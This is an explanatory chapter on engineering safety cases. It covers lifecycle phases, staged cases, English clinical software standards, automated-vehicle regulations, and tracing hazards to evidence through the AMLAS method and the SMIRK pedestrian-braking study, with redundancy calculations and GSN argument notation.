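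A second case may also be needed because the evidence for a claim does not exist yet. The British government gave this reason for not setting a numerical safety target for self-driving vehicles, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, the Department for Transport expects early deployments to be too small and too local for statistically significant conclusions about whether vehicles meet such a target. Collision figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to allow a vehicle on the road.

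Evidence from a similar system can partly fill this gap. The same consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It warns that the results come from one operator and may not hold for other operators or for future British deployments. An author who uses such evidence has to argue that the two systems and their surroundings are similar enough.

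A change of responsibility is a weaker reason. The maker of an insulin pump cannot train every hospital's nurses, so it can only specify the training that safe use requires, and someone at the hospital has to show that the nurses received it. But a patient's risk is the same whoever signs the documents, and if each organisation analyses only the part it controls, perhaps nobody will analyse how the parts work together. When responsibility changes hands, the new organisation should take over the argument, but the old one should not stop its analysis where its contract ends.

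The most general reason to limit a safety case to one lifecycle phase is that nobody can check a claim about a system's whole life when the claim is made, because it covers software that nobody has written and operators who have not yet bought the system. A long-range safety claim is reasonable when engineers state the conditions it depends on and someone keeps checking them. A bridge designer, for example, may reasonably plan for a century of traffic, because engineers understand well how steel and concrete age and inspectors will return to look for cracks. Such a claim is much harder to support for a product whose behaviour can change with each download.

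The EU regulation turns part of a lifetime claim into something an authority can check. It defines the *lifetime* of a driving system as the period in which the system is available on the vehicle, and its *lifecycle* as everything from design to decommissioning. Manufacturers must ensure that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, and must have processes for managing safety over that time. On the day of approval, an inspector can gather process evidence by examining those processes, but cannot examine the next ten years of driving. A safety case for release therefore needs one claim about how safe the present version is and a separate one about how the manufacturer will detect and respond to changes.

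A short phase also takes less evidence to assure, as do the first few aircraft of a new fleet. But someone has to make the next case before the phase ends, and be willing to stop the system if the evidence is not good enough.

### Staged safety cases

Large projects often produce a series of safety cases. Kelly describes the scheme in a 1997 British defence standard for software, Defence Standard 00-55, which called for a preliminary, an interim and an operational case. Nuclear projects place a case before construction, when changing a drawing is still much cheaper than changing concrete. Each stage supports different claims:

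| Stage | When | What the authors can claim | What they cannot claim yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After review of the requirements, before detailed design | They have identified the main hazards and have a credible plan for controlling them and showing it | The design controls the hazards |
| Interim, or before construction | After initial design and early validation | A system built to this design should control the known hazards | The finished system matches the design |
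| Operational | Just before service | The system, as built and tested, is acceptably safe for the stated use | People will keep using and maintaining it as the case assumes |
| In operation | At regular reviews and after changes | Risk has stayed within the approved level | The next version, or use in new conditions, will be as safe |

A preliminary case, written before there is anything to test, is meant to get agreement on the hazards, the standards that apply and the kind of evidence that will count, while changes are still cheap. Kelly describes what happened without one at Sellafield, where British Nuclear Fuels designed a plant more or less independently of its safety case. The designers settled on a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so significant that nobody could write a convincing case. An expensive redesign followed the same procedure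 and ran into different problems. The company reached an acceptable design only with the third redesign, when it made the safety case part of the design requirements.

A preliminary case can also do harm if readers mistake it for a later one. Its testing section describes tests the project intends to run, and its conclusion explains why the project believes the system will be safe. A manager who reads only the conclusion could think that tests have already shown the system to be safe. The first page of the case for each stage should therefore state the decision it supports, such as "permission to begin detailed design".

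At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the operators presented safety cases before they first loaded fuel, before they first generated power and before they exported it to the national grid. These milestones make good boundaries between phases because each introduces a new hazard. Loading the fuel puts radioactive material into the reactor, generating power adds heat that the cooling systems must remove, and connecting to the grid exposes the station to faults outside the site. Tests completed at one milestone can become evidence for the next, as long as the hazards they covered are still controlled in the same way.

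The operational safety case starts to go out of date as soon as the system enters service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes *practical drift*, in which people gradually relax safety measures to get better performance. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a runway, using cameras and a neural network to estimate its position. A backup takes over when the network becomes unreliable. In clear weather, operators might delay the switch to the backup so that each aircraft spends less time on the runway. When nothing bad happens, nobody regards the delay as a violation, and people may relax other safety measures in the same way. The aircraft is then operating at a higher risk than the authorities approved, but the increase is hard to notice because nothing has gone wrong.

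No single event marks the end of this case's validity, so someone has to measure the drift. Denney and Pai attach indicators to the parts of a safety case. One indicator counts sideways runway departures against a target of one per million taxi operations. An airport with 300 such operations a day would need about nine years to reach a million, so this indicator alone would respond far too slowly. They also propose counting how often the neural network should have disengaged but did not. These failures can show that a safety measure is weakening before an aircraft leaves the runway. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it does not test whether the indicators would catch real drift in time.

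### Separate cases for the manufacturer and the hospital

Health software in England has two safety standards, one for its manufacture and one for its deployment. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risk, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer for the whole of development. DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy the software, such as hospital trusts and general practices. According to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, both manufacturers and deploying organisations must carry out a risk assessment.

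The manufacturer of a prescribing system that warns doctors about dangerous doses can test whether the warning appears for every drug in its database. It cannot show that a particular hospital transferred its old allergy records correctly, that doctors there read the warnings, or that wards have a paper procedure for when the network fails. The hospital can show these things, but it usually cannot inspect the source code. A patient is safe only if the manufacturer's claims about the software and the hospital's claims about how it is set up and used are both true.

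The versions now in force, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies currently have a duty to "have regard to" these standards. This is weaker than a duty to comply, although some official guidance describes compliance as legally required. Parliament has since provided for a stronger duty. A change in force since July 2025 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and another in force since February 2026 allows the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. It consulted the public on revising both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, as its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* records.

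Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They also identified gaps in areas including collaboration between organisations, interactions between complex systems and the governance of AI, and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Several of these gaps lie where one organisation's safety case ends and another's begins, so having two standards is not enough to ensure a good handover.

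The boundary is harder to manage now that many suppliers change their systems continuously in small steps instead of delivering a finished system once, because a hospital may have to reconsider its own safety case after each change. Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* quotes a 2024 letter in which Baroness Merron, the minister for patient safety, wrote that the standards require risk management throughout the life of electronic patient records, "including version upgrades". A hospital with three staff and forty suppliers would find that difficult. A supplier can help by stating which of the hospital's assumptions each update affects.

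### Where vehicle rules draw the line

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations body for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for automated driving, which are due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, listed as number 185 in the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a Global Technical Regulation. In Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), lawyers explain that the UN Regulation binds countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and it has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

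Both instruments require the manufacturer to make a safety case and to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case. The manufacturer must also monitor and report on its vehicles once they are on the road, and must run a safety management system, which UN News (2026) describes as audited and covering the full life cycle. But an authority still decides whether to approve the system at a particular time, using the evidence it has then.

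The European Commission's 2022 regulation limits approval by use as well as by time. As published, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and automated parking in predefined facilities. Manufacturers set the boundaries of the operational design domain, and the vehicle must recognise them and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so applicants should work from the consolidated version now in force, dated 24 March 2026.

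Britain divides the lifecycle of a self-driving vehicle at authorisation. The draft Statement of Safety Principles, which the government published on 17 June 2026, contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and operating only within the vehicle's design limits. Ministers will use them to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The standard is that of a "careful and competent" human driver, which the government considers higher than that of the average driver. Separately, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to report every year on how the authorised fleet performs, including against the principles.

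The draft leaves the moment when the car returns control to a person to other rules, and software updates to the conditions attached to each authorisation. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The industry association ITS UK supported the draft, but asked for clear definitions, objective measures and practical evidence requirements in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Without them, a manufacturer and an official could interpret "maintain control" differently and both believe they had applied the principle.

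China is preparing a mandatory national standard that builds on the UN template. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that it will set more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which may ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within the conditions they are designed for. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that drafting was complete by late June and that the standard was going through approval. In an interview in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, gives July 2027 as the planned start date, but the ministry statement that Xinhua reports gives no date. Li also expects the standard to create a legal duty to report monitoring results after release and to hold manufacturers responsible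 for the vehicle's whole life.

### Whether testing ever ends

All these rules rely on monitoring after release, which Eriksson (2026) criticises in *A Laboratory on the Road*, an article about the EU regulation of 2022. Eriksson writes that because nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how an automated vehicle will behave in open traffic, European regulators have limited where the vehicles may drive, turned to testing the whole system in chosen scenarios, and moved towards road tests and surveillance after sale. Eriksson argues that this last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In this view, approval never resolves the uncertainty, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, and the public become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

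Eriksson is right that reports from approved vehicles are, in effect, test results, but approval is still a separate decision. A manufacturer may not sell a vehicle for unsupervised use until the vehicle is approved, and to obtain approval it must demonstrate that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. A promise to collect more evidence later does not make up for inadequate evidence at that point. Monitoring can help manufacturers correct dangerous faults sooner, but it cannot protect people who are hurt before the first report.

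The size of the first release strongly affects how many failures occur before the operator can stop the service. In the safety-driver example, 1,000 driverless cars would together have about 14 failures a day, so the public would be exposed to many failures even if the operator stopped after one day. Ten driverless cars would have about one failure a week, and the operator could stop after the first. A team writing a release case should treat the first months as a trial if it expects to learn important things from operation. The case for those months should specify a small fleet, a distance limit and a rule for stopping, and people on the road should know that a trial is under way.

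### Handover between phases

A series of bounded cases can leave gaps. The trial case and the release case may each be sound within their limits, yet both miss a danger because each team assumed that the other had dealt with it. The British draft leaves such a gap for other rules to fill. Even if a car and its user both drive well, a crash can happen in the seconds when control passes from one to the other. The EU regulation, as published in 2022, removes that danger by allowing vehicles with both manual and automated modes to switch between them only when stationary.

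Most gaps between phases need a careful handover. Under British naval guidance that Kelly quotes, project teams should update the safety case at each major procurement milestone until they hand the ship to the organisation that will maintain it. The guidance describes the ideal as a "seamless development" from one phase to the next. One way to achieve this is to keep a single safety case throughout the system's life and label every claim with a phase and a date. Separate documents can also work. Either way, the people in charge of the next phase need the assumptions, open hazards and monitoring duties from the previous one.

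The operator has to make the assumptions in the design case true. If the engineers assumed that someone would clean the cameras every day, the operator needs to know this and have a way to check that it happens. The EU regulation requires the operating manual to set out the maintenance, operating restrictions, environmental conditions and staffing that safety depends on. The manufacturer submits the manual with the application for approval, the authority attaches it to the certificate, and the owner and operator must have access to it. People may not follow the manual, so the operator's own case still has to show that the cameras are cleaned every day.

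A hazard marked closed in one phase is easy to overlook if its control is missing in the next. Suppose the software was slow to recognise lorries reversing out of driveways during the trial. The safety drivers caught every instance, and an engineer marked the hazard "controlled". The entry was correct for the trial. If the release team copies it without asking what controlled the hazard, driverless cars will enter service with a known fault and no protection against it. Each entry in a hazard log should therefore name the control and the phases in which it exists. Removing the safety drivers would then reopen every hazard they controlled.

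Monitoring can disappear in the same way. Safety drivers report near misses as part of their job, so a driverless fleet loses those reports unless the operator arranges for the cars to record near misses. Reported incidents might fall after release only because nobody was reporting them. For each warning sign, the handover should specify how to measure it, what level requires action, who receives the result and who has the authority to stop the system.

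The organisation that takes over should be able to refuse the handover. A hospital given 40 conditions for safe use may be able to meet only 30, which is a reason to delay or to ask for a different design. If the hospital signs for all 40 because the contract requires a signature, the manufacturer's safety case will depend on ten conditions that nobody is meeting.

Information also has to travel back to the manufacturer. A hospital that discovers a dangerous fault in its prescribing software can protect its own patients by changing a procedure. It may not know which other hospitals run the same version, but the manufacturer does. If the hospital never reports the fault, the other hospitals' safety cases will keep relying on a claim that it has found to be false.

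## From hazard analysis to design measures and evidence

A reviewer should be able to pick any hazard from the hazard log and follow it to a safety requirement, a design measure, a test of that measure and a claim in the safety case. If any of these is missing, either the hazard has not been controlled or there is no evidence that the control works.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works through the early links from hazard analysis to design measures and evidence for a self-driving car that must stop if someone is on a pedestrian crossing. The car drives in daylight on British urban roads. Its camera takes 30 frames a second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues,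 2021) reuses the example in a method for building a machine-learning component and its safety case together.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) then applied the whole method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system for country roads. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, so its results are not evidence about real cars. But the researchers published their requirements and test results in enough detail for an outsider to check the links between them.

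### One hazard from analysis to claim

The hazard is that the car approaches an occupied crossing without having detected the pedestrian. The table follows it through seven steps.

| Step | At the crossing | Design decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the hazard | The car has not detected a pedestrian on the crossing ahead | Where and when the car will drive | The hazard analysis and the records behind it |
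| 2. Estimate the risk | A collision at 60 km/h could easily be fatal | How much risk to accept | Accident data, and how often cars meet people at crossings |
| 3. Set a safety requirement | Detect pedestrians from 50 m away | The limits | Calculations showing that these limits would control the hazard |
| 4. Choose a measure | A neural network linked to the brakes | This measure instead of others | Comparison with the rejected options |
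| 5. Verify the measure | Test the network on pictures its developers have not seen | None, unless a failure leads to a redesign | Test results |
| 6. Record the residual risk | Pedestrians whom the network still misses | Whether to accept this risk or add a measure | Known failures and their estimated frequency |
| 7. Cite the results | "The detector meets its safety requirements on British urban roads in daylight" | None | The results of steps 1 to 6, each linked to the claim |

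In step 2, Borg and colleagues rated two hazards at a workshop. They rated missing a pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver could still brake. They rated "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, as severe and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The first rating depends on having a driver who can brake, so it would not hold for a driverless car.

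For step 3, Gauerhof and colleagues set three requirements. The detector must identify everyone on or near the crossing when the car is 50 m away from it. It may miss a person in at most one frame in five, and it must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 m limit is meant to let the car stop comfortably from 60 km/h. The researchers assume that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds, and its braking distance is

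v² / 2a = (16.7 m/s)² / (2 × 5.6 m/s²) ≈ 25 m

This is half the stated stopping distance of 50 m. The difference is on the safe side, since it leaves 25 m, or 1.5 seconds at full speed, for confirming the detection and applying the brakes. A safety case should include the purpose of this margin, because otherwise an engineer who notices the spare 25 m might use it up by letting the car go faster.

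The limit of one missed frame in five allows for a computer that may be too slow to find every object in every frame. It relies on the next component in the car to ignore changes that last for a single frame, and that behaviour needs its own test. The 50 cm limit rests on a judgement that an error of that size leaves enough room around the pedestrian.

Some requirements are less closely tied to the hazard. SMIRK has to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility study and system tests. These checks showed that the simulated system worked with such a detector, but not that 93% accuracy makes the risk acceptable. That accuracy may also be too low to meet the one-in-five limit, because a detector that misses 7% of frames at random will miss two or more frames in about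 4% of five-frame sequences.

Step 6 is easy to neglect after a successful test. Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, and it started braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one case the person started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced the collision speed. SMIRK's top safety requirement requires only that it begin braking when a collision is imminent, so all 25 runs count as passes, but the two collisions still belong in the record of residual risk.

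### The order of preference among measures

Engineers usually prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they try to reduce it, then to guard against it. They rely on warnings or training only as a last resort.

| Preference | Example at the crossing | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Keep the car on roads that pedestrians cannot enter | Pedestrians really cannot get onto these roads, and the car cannot leave them |
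| Reduce it | Limit the car to 30 km/h near crossings | The limiter works, and the lower speed shortens braking and makes injuries less severe |
| Guard against it | Detect pedestrians and brake automatically | The detector and brakes work nearly every time, in all the intended conditions |
| Warn or train | Tell a human driver to take over | Drivers notice the warning, understand it and act in time, even after months without one |

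Evidence is harder to collect for measures further down the list because more things have to work each time. Halving the speed to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from 25 m to about 6 m. A calculation and a few tests of the limiter and brakes can support that claim. A detector has to detect each new pedestrian, so its developers need far more test cases.

Measures that rely on people also need evidence about behaviour. In one of the AMLAS examples, a car monitors the light level and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. The light sensor is easy to test, but it is much harder to show that a driver who has been reading messages will be ready before the next crossing. A training certificate is only process evidence, because it shows that the driver attended the course.

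Borg and colleagues cite a review that sorts machine-learning techniques in a similar way, into safe design, greater robustness and the detection of errors during operation. But for a car that depends on detecting pedestrians, all of these techniques improve a guard. To move up the list, the designers would have to change how fast or where the car drives.

The order is a guide and has exceptions. A footbridge is meant to remove the hazard, but if it has long flights of stairs, people may cross the road underneath it, where drivers no longer expect them and detectors are no longer set up for them. An ALARP claim should include the reasons for rejecting each option higher on the list.

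### What each AMLAS stage contributes

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. Each of its six stages contributes to both the design and the safety case.

| Stage | Contribution to the design | Contribution to the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides how much of the system's safety depends on the detector, given the other sensors and people who could compensate for its errors | The top claim, with the system and environment to which it applies |
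| 2. Requirements | Turns "identify pedestrians" into measurable limits, such as a position error of at most 5 pixels | Reviews or simulations showing that the limits preserve the original purpose |
| 3. Data | Specifies the pictures to collect, including distances, weather and partly hidden people | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | Produces the model and settles trade-offs, such as missed pedestrians against false alarms | A log of decisions and the developers' own test results |
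| 5. Verification | Exposes failures that send the developers back to earlier stages | Independent results for every requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Adds monitoring and ways of tolerating the model's errors | Tests of the whole system and a log of the errors to expect |

The method mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before release. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a later account of AMLAS, that their work concerns traditional components such as image classifiers rather than large language models.

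Stage 3 can reveal a problem before anyone trains a model. Gauerhof and colleagues compared their data requirements with JAAD, a public collection of road videos from North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD had no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no fog, no running pedestrians and no pedestrians with umbrellas. Most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 m. On a standard measure that averages over several false-alarm rates, a network trained on JAAD missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. Pedestrians who look small are mostly far away, and the 50 m requirement concerns distant pedestrians. The comparison showed designers which pictures to collect and showed a reviewer that the existing pictures could not support the claim.

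Stage 5 of AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for each requirement, using data the developers have not seen, so that they cannot tune the model to pass.

SMIRK's results show how much the unseen data can matter. To prevent ghost braking, Borg and colleagues added a "safety cage", whose main part is a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training pictures. They tested the detector with and without the cage, first on the developers' own test pictures and then on the independent verification pictures:

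| | Without the cage | With the cage |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' pictures: false detections within 80 m | 444 | 13 |
| Developers' pictures: missed pedestrians within 50 m | 173 | 193 |
| Verification pictures: false detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Verification pictures: missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

On the developers' pictures, the cage seemed to remove nearly all the false detections while adding 20 misses. On the verification pictures, it added 2,762 misses, which raised the miss rate within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%. The system still passed because the requirement allowed 7%.

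In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the extra misses were of a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification pictures. The cage probably rejected him because the adults in the training pictures wore only casual or business clothes. All the simulated pedestrians followed the same set of scripted movements, so about a third of the verification pictures within 50 m should show him. On that estimate, the system with the cage missed him in about 8% of his pictures, above the 7% limit. This does not show in the average because the system did much better with the other two figures, a woman and a child.

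A measure against one hazard had made another worse, especially for people whose job is to stand in the road. AMLAS calls for a log of the errors to expect from a model. SMIRK's log covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and objects too close for the cage to assess, but not the worker. The whole-system tests did not expose the problem either, since SMIRK braked correctly in all four scenarios that included him. Paterson and colleagues describe how, when verification shows that a model breaks a requirement in some conditions, developers should revise the requirements and collect more data. Verification could not trigger those steps here because the requirement applied only to average performance.

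Stage 6 covers how the rest of the system can tolerate the detector's errors. The AMLAS guidance suggests deciding whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several consecutive frames. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, it will be right in at least three frames out of five about 94% of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian throughout, the detector will be wrong in all five frames and the vote will not help.

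SMIRK's errors tended to cluster. With the cage in place, 2.3% of five-frame sequences in the verification images had two or more misses within 80 m, compared with about 0.4% if the same number of misses had been scattered at random. The design also makes the cage's errors last longer, because once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as a false alarm in every later frame.

### Redundancy and the argument it needs

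Voting over several frames is a form of redundancy, as is adding a second sensor. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) surveys reusable solutions of this kind, called *design patterns*, and reusable outlines for parts of a safety case, called *argument patterns*. The design patterns include two-channel systems, three-channel systems with a majority vote, and several separately written versions of a program.

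Gleirscher and Kugele point out that engineers who adopt a design pattern may have to support several claims: that it makes the components more reliable, the whole system more reliable, or the whole system safer. Their survey found little research on how the patterns improve claims about system safety. An author who cites "triple redundancy" therefore still has to explain how it supports the claim being made.

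Suppose the car has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and that each misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses a pedestrian only when both fail, which happens once in 10,000 encounters if the failures are independent. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it misses a pedestrian when either fails, or about once in 50 encounters. The first arrangement misses fewer pedestrians than the second but causes more ghost braking. SMIRK uses the second arrangement, braking only after the radar, the pedestrian detector and the safety cage have all accepted the object.

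As with the two brake control units, the figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on independence. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the lidar misses 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the result is 1 in 10,000. If it misses 1 in 10 of them, because heavy rain or a parked van often defeats both sensors, the result is 1 in 1,000. Each sensor's own test results might look the same in both cases. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how the sensors fail together:

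| Design choice | Claim it needs | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use two sensors | Each detects pedestrians well enough by itself | Separate tests of each sensor |
| Use different kinds of sensor with separate power supplies | Whatever defeats one sensor seldom defeats the other | Analysis of shared causes, and tests of both sensors on the same approaches |
| Brake if either sensor detects someone | The car still brakes when one sensor has failed | Tests with one sensor deliberately disabled |
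| Use the whole arrangement | It prevents more harm than the extra ghost braking causes | System tests that cover both hazards |

The evidence for the second claim has to come from occasions when one sensor fails. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, if the camera missed 29 pedestrians and the lidar detected them all, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the lidar misses no more than 1 in 10 such pedestrians. With one camera miss per 100 encounters, they would need about 2,900 encounters to collect 29 misses. Engineers can speed this up by choosing difficult scenes, but then they must show that these scenes resemble those in which the camera misses pedestrians in actual use.

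Two sensors can also share a cause of failure outside their hardware. If the engineers developed both channels from the same list of hazards, neither is likely to handle a situation that the list leaves out.

### One hazard analysis with two uses

Designers use a hazard analysis to decide what to build. The safety case later cites the same analysis as evidence that the developers found the hazards. If the analysis misses a hazard, the system lacks a control for it, and the safety case contains a false claim that the list of hazards is complete.

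To keep their example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. If a manufacturer kept this assumption for a real car, it would set no requirement covering a person who steps into the road 20 m before the crossing. The developers would have no reason to collect pictures of such people or to test how the car responds to them. The safety case could still look complete, with a control, a test and a claim for every hazard on the list. More tests based on the same list would make the case look stronger without revealing the omission.

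Following AMLAS correctly would not reveal it either, because the method's argument explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption, so a reviewer who receives only the case for the detector should ask to see the justification.

Some of the evidence that a hazard list is complete has to come from outside the analysis that produced it. The manufacturer could compare the list with accident records, which would show that cars also hit people away from crossings. A second team could analyse the car with a different method, without seeing the first list. During supervised trials, safety drivers could report every dangerous situation, and engineers could count how many were not on the list. A high count would suggest that others remain undiscovered. Borg and colleagues also followed ISO 21448, a road-vehicle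 standard for hazards that can arise even when no part has broken. The standard separates tests of known dangerous scenarios from a search for unknown ones.

When someone finds a missing hazard, the engineers need to add a control to the car and reconsider every claim that relied on the old list of hazards. If they only added a line to the hazard log and a test to the plan, they would leave in place the claim that the original analysis was thorough.

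### Trace links and later changes

A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two items, such as a hazard and the requirement that controls it. Engineers can follow these links in both directions to find which hazard is no longer under control when a test fails, or which tests and claims a proposed change might invalidate.

Suppose that an operator wants to raise the car's maximum speed from 60 to 80 km/h. The neural network would stay the same, but its part of the case would be affected because the speed limit is linked to the 50 m requirement. At 80 km/h the braking distance is about 44 m, which leaves only 6 m, or a quarter of a second, for detecting the pedestrian and applying the brakes. The engineers have to increase the detection distance, check whether the training pictures include pedestrians that far away, repeat the detection tests and reconsider the claim that the car stops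 in time. They don't have to repeat their checks on whether people labelled the existing pictures correctly.

A new camera would affect a different set of claims. Gauerhof and colleagues require training pictures to match the format and position of the car's camera, because lenses distort images in different ways. The engineers would use those two requirements to trace the effects of the change from the camera to the training data, the model and all of its test results.

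Borg and colleagues recorded such links in a grid that matches SMIRK's 12 machine-learning requirements with 19 data requirements. The grid leaves out a twentieth data requirement, that the pictures include examples both with and without pedestrians. The examples without pedestrians include pictures of a cylinder, which the researchers found essential for training the detector to tell people from simple shapes. An engineer who used only the grid to decide which pictures were safe to delete would not see that the cylinder pictures are needed.

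A link can also connect the right items and still hide a mistake. One SMIRK requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one frame. This allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues count the measured 2.3% with the safety cage as a pass, although it fails the requirement as written. A reviewer has to compare the numbers at both ends of the link to find this mistake.

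Software can help with such checks. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, cite research showing that engineers mostly work out by hand how a change affects a safety case, sometimes without any trace information. They propose storing the case in a form that links each claim to the design files and analyses behind it, with rules that a program can recheck after a change. They demonstrate the method on an underwater robot. Such a rule could flag a test that uses a looser limit than its requirement, but it could not establish whether the required limit was strict enough.

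### Where the chain breaks

One common error is to include a measure without testing it. Gauerhof and colleagues require their detector to cope with known component failures, such as scratched lenses. They had no pictures from worn cameras and no validated way to simulate wear, so they reported that they could not assess this requirement. They were right to report this, because it keeps the gap visible. A partial test is more likely to mislead. If engineers test the light sensor that triggers a handover but not whether drivers take over, they may log the whole measure as verified.

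Engineers can also produce evidence that has no connection to a hazard. For example, they can prove mathematically that a network's answer for one picture will stay the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues comment that such a proof gives little information about how the network will perform in rain. Even a correct proof supports a claim about pedestrians only if someone can relate the change in pixel values to a real condition.

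The third error is to close a hazard with a document. Suppose SMIRK's developers had noticed the problem with the construction worker, added an instruction to the manual not to use the system near roadworks, and marked the hazard "closed". The instruction is the weakest kind of design measure, and the manual is evidence only that someone wrote it. The developers would still need evidence that drivers read it, recognise roadworks in time and switch the system off. They could correct the fault by adding construction workers to the training pictures and testing the system on workers who were not in those pictures.

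## Building the safety argument while the design can still change

A safety case has to explain why test results justify its claims; trace links from hazards to those results are not enough. Engineers can write that explanation when the system is finished, or start it while the design is still a sketch. Starting early creates extra work, because they have to update the argument whenever the design changes, but it means they can respond to a gap in the argument by improving the system. If they find the gap a week before release, they are more likely to revise the text instead.

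### Claims, reasoning, context and evidence

According to Hawkins, safety arguments still follow a structure that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. Toulmin separated a claim from the data that support it and from the *warrant*, the reason the data support the claim. For an insulin pump, the data might be bench tests in which the flow limiter always worked, and the claim might be that the limiter will protect patients. The warrant is that the bench tests resemble real use. If the argument omits the warrant, a reviewer may not think to ask whether the tests covered the temperatures the pump reaches under a coat or on a beach.

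Many authors draw their arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. The defining document is SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company. The notation gives each part of an argument its own shape:

| Element | Shape | Example from the pump's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The risk of low blood sugar is adequately addressed |
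| Strategy (the reasoning) | Parallelogram | Argue about each hazard in turn |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The hazard log that lists the hazards |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Results of tests before release |

The top claim is at the head of the page. Solid-headed arrows point down from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows point sideways to the context that defines its terms. A small diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning that nobody has supported it yet. Early in a project most claims have diamonds, so the diagram also shows what the team still has to build or find out.

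An arrow in the diagram means only that the author thinks the lower claims support the upper one, so a tidy diagram can contain a bad argument. A reviewer has to judge each step by asking whether the upper claim could be false even if everything below it were true.

### Risk, confidence and operational arguments

Hawkins divides a safety case into three linked arguments:

| Argument | What it has to explain | Example for the pump |
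|---|---|---|
| Risk | How the system controls each hazard | The limiter stops the flow before the patient receives an overdose |
| Confidence | Why people can trust the evidence and reasoning in the risk argument | The meter that measured the flow was accurate |
| Operational | Why the conditions that the designers assumed will hold in use | Nurses know the user's guide and follow it |

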